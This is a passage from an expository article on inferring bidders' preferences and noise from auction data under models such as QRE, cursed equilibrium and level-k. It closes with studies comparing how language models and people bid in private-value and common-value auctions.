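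They describe payoffs as a weighted sum of known features and assume they know the overall size of the weights. They can then recover both payoffs and noise if play isn't completely random and the choices contain enough information to separate the weights. The error falls with the square root of the number of observations. If the assumed size is wrong, the noise estimate is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still right. In their simulations, this held even when the assumed size was off by a factor of ten.

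*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single person, where assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward. For auctions, this suggests that an analyst could learn how many dollars the pleasure of winning is worth to a bidder without knowing how careful she is. But this works only if the model describes her beliefs correctly. QRE misdescribes the beliefs of a cursed bidder, so the preferences it infers differ from her actual ones by more than scale.

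Inferring rewards also takes a lot of data when a game has many options. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses QRE as well and covers two-player games. Its bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of observations but grows with the squares of the numbers of available actions. If both players can bid between 0 and 10 in whole cents instead of steps of 0.50, each has 1,001 options instead of 21. All else equal, the same guarantee takes more than 2,000 times as many observations.

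Other researchers relax the assumption that players understand each other. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025), whose name is unrelated to level-k, lets each player be wrong about what the others want. The paper derives bounds on the error in an analyst's predictions of behavior if she ignores such mistakes. Allowing for them makes the calculation harder, and a search can settle on an estimate that isn't the best one. A cursed bidder makes a different mistake. She may know that her rivals want to make money and still not connect their bids with their signals.

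An analyst can also infer values without assuming equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a method by Denis Nekipelov and others for online advertising auctions, where bids often go up and down in cycles that don't look like equilibrium. The method assumes only that, over many auctions, a bidder does nearly as well as she could have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This assumption seems reasonable for a company that bids thousands of times a day on something whose value it knows, but it would fail for people who keep falling for the winner's curse. In the four-bidder second-price auction, fully cursed bidders lose an average of 60 cents per auction, which they could avoid by never bidding.

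Bidders' values are also harder to infer when bidders learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human error assume that people's behavior does not change over time. An analyst who pools a bidder's early and late auctions makes this assumption, and will treat the change in her bids as noise or infer a preference somewhere between those her early and late bids suggest.

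### What an analyst can do

One remedy is to estimate several models and report the range of rewards they imply. In the second-price example, an average price of $100 implied an average value of about $91 to $106, depending on the model. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) does this more systematically within one model. It estimates the whole set of payoffs that could explain the observed play, assuming that play is an exact or approximate equilibrium.

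Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the range can be too wide to use. Its width depends on which models the analyst thought of, so it isn't a confidence interval. If all the models leave out the pleasure of winning, the truth may lie outside the range. If she allows every possible planner, the range is unlimited, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A range is most useful when the decision hardly depends on which model is right, as with the reserve prices that cost a seller only 2 or 3 percent of her revenue.

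Another remedy is to measure people's errors in a task where their rewards are known, and then correct for those errors elsewhere. Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025), in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, asked people to sell an item that cost them 85 coins. The lower of two offers won, and a chart showed how likely the rival, a computer, was to make each offer. People asked for too little, which is the seller's version of overbidding, so an analyst who assumed perfect choices would misjudge their costs. A model with logit errors and risk aversion reduced the squared error in estimated costs by an order of magnitude.

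QRE did much worse at recovering private values in Bajari and Hortacsu's test, but there the analyst also had to estimate each bidder's chance of winning. Kayongo and colleagues take no position on whether their model describes how people think. Everyone in their main experiment had the same cost, so the experiment is weak evidence that the correction would work for other costs.

This approach takes extra experiments, and it fails if people's behavior changes from one task to the next, as the students' risk aversion did between Bajari and Hortacsu's three-bidder and six-bidder auctions. The analyst also needs some idea of what kind of error to look for. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and others that tried to learn people's biases from their behavior across similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

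Varying the environment helps expose a false reward because its value has to change to keep fitting the behavior. If an analyst explains fully cursed bids by a pleasure in winning, that pleasure must be worth nothing with two bidders, $6 with four and $8.57 with seven. A χ of 1 fits the bids at all three group sizes, but no fixed pleasure in winning does.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses varied environments to find a reward function that also works in new ones. The method can still work when a person is slightly wrong about her goal, but it assumes that one reward function close to the true one explains her behavior in every environment. That assumption can fail for cursed bidders, as the changing pleasure in winning shows. Someone's way of thinking may also change with the environment, as when bidders watch a falling clock and remember what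 winning implies. Armstrong and Mindermann's "habit" explanation can fit any number of environments, so varying the environment helps only an analyst who has already ruled out such explanations.

The last remedy is to predict behavior in a new setting before looking at the data. Avery and Kagel's auctions in which one bidder got an extra $1 for winning are a good test. Equilibrium predicts that the advantaged bidder always wins. If both bidders are fully cursed, she wins about 78 percent of the time. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), she won 62 to 71 percent of the time. Equilibrium clearly failed the test and cursedness did moderately well, although something else, perhaps ordinary noise, lowered her win rate further.

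Such a test needs a setting where the models make different predictions, and even then a correct prediction doesn't prove that the reward is right. For example, the bidder who wants to lose money but always acts against that goal also wins 78 percent of the time.

### Language models as bidders

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, so it matters whether models of human bidders also describe how language models bid. The evidence so far suggests that language models share some broad patterns with human bidders, but not the direction or size of their errors.

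Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five language models bid in groups of three and compared their bids with people's. They reconstructed the human bids from published averages, so those figures are approximate. The table gives the bids' average distance from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The private-value and common-value rows use different kinds of benchmark and aren't directly comparable.

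| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values, first-price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Private values, second-price | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Common values, first-price | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Common values, second-price | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

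With common values, all five language models did worse in the first-price auction than in the second-price one, as people do. But in second-price auctions with private values, about 92 percent of people's errors are overbids, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were underbids. If we estimated a pleasure in winning from people's bids and used it to predict how GPT-4o and Gemini bid, we would wrongly expect both to overbid.

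GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly with private values but made substantial errors with common values. An analyst who estimated its λ from the private-value auctions would expect hardly any errors in the common-value ones. Cursedness could produce this pattern, since it has no effect with private values, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because more than three quarters of the signals contained no information about the object's value. The object was worth between 20 and 29, and each signal was within 20 of its value, so any signal from 9 to 40 was equally likely whatever the object was worth.

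A bidder who knows both ranges should estimate the value at 24.50 for all those signals. In the second-price auction, a fully cursed bidder with a signal of 24.50 would bid only about 0.34 more than in equilibrium. Large errors are therefore more likely to come from trusting the signal too much than from overlooking what winning implies. An analyst who estimated χ from these errors would misread them, much as with the people whose estimated χ was above 1.

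*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also finds the winner's curse when ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions. Both shaded their bids, but not enough when their estimates were high. Feedback on past auctions reduced the problem, whereas Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning in their repeated auctions. The equilibrium bid was not always the best one against these opponents. The experiment used simulated bidders, not people, so it can't show how real people would respond.

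An important difference between language models and people may be how they learn. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a language model picks a level of reasoning at the start of a repeated game and keeps it, while people revise their beliefs as they play. If so, level-k might describe language models over more rounds than it describes people.

Comparing the precision (λ) of language models with that of people is harder still. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates λ for language models but does not compare it with human estimates, partly because the payoffs in the formula don't match those in the games. λ also depends on the unit of payoff, and there is no way to convert between the dollars people earn and the points a language model sees in a prompt.
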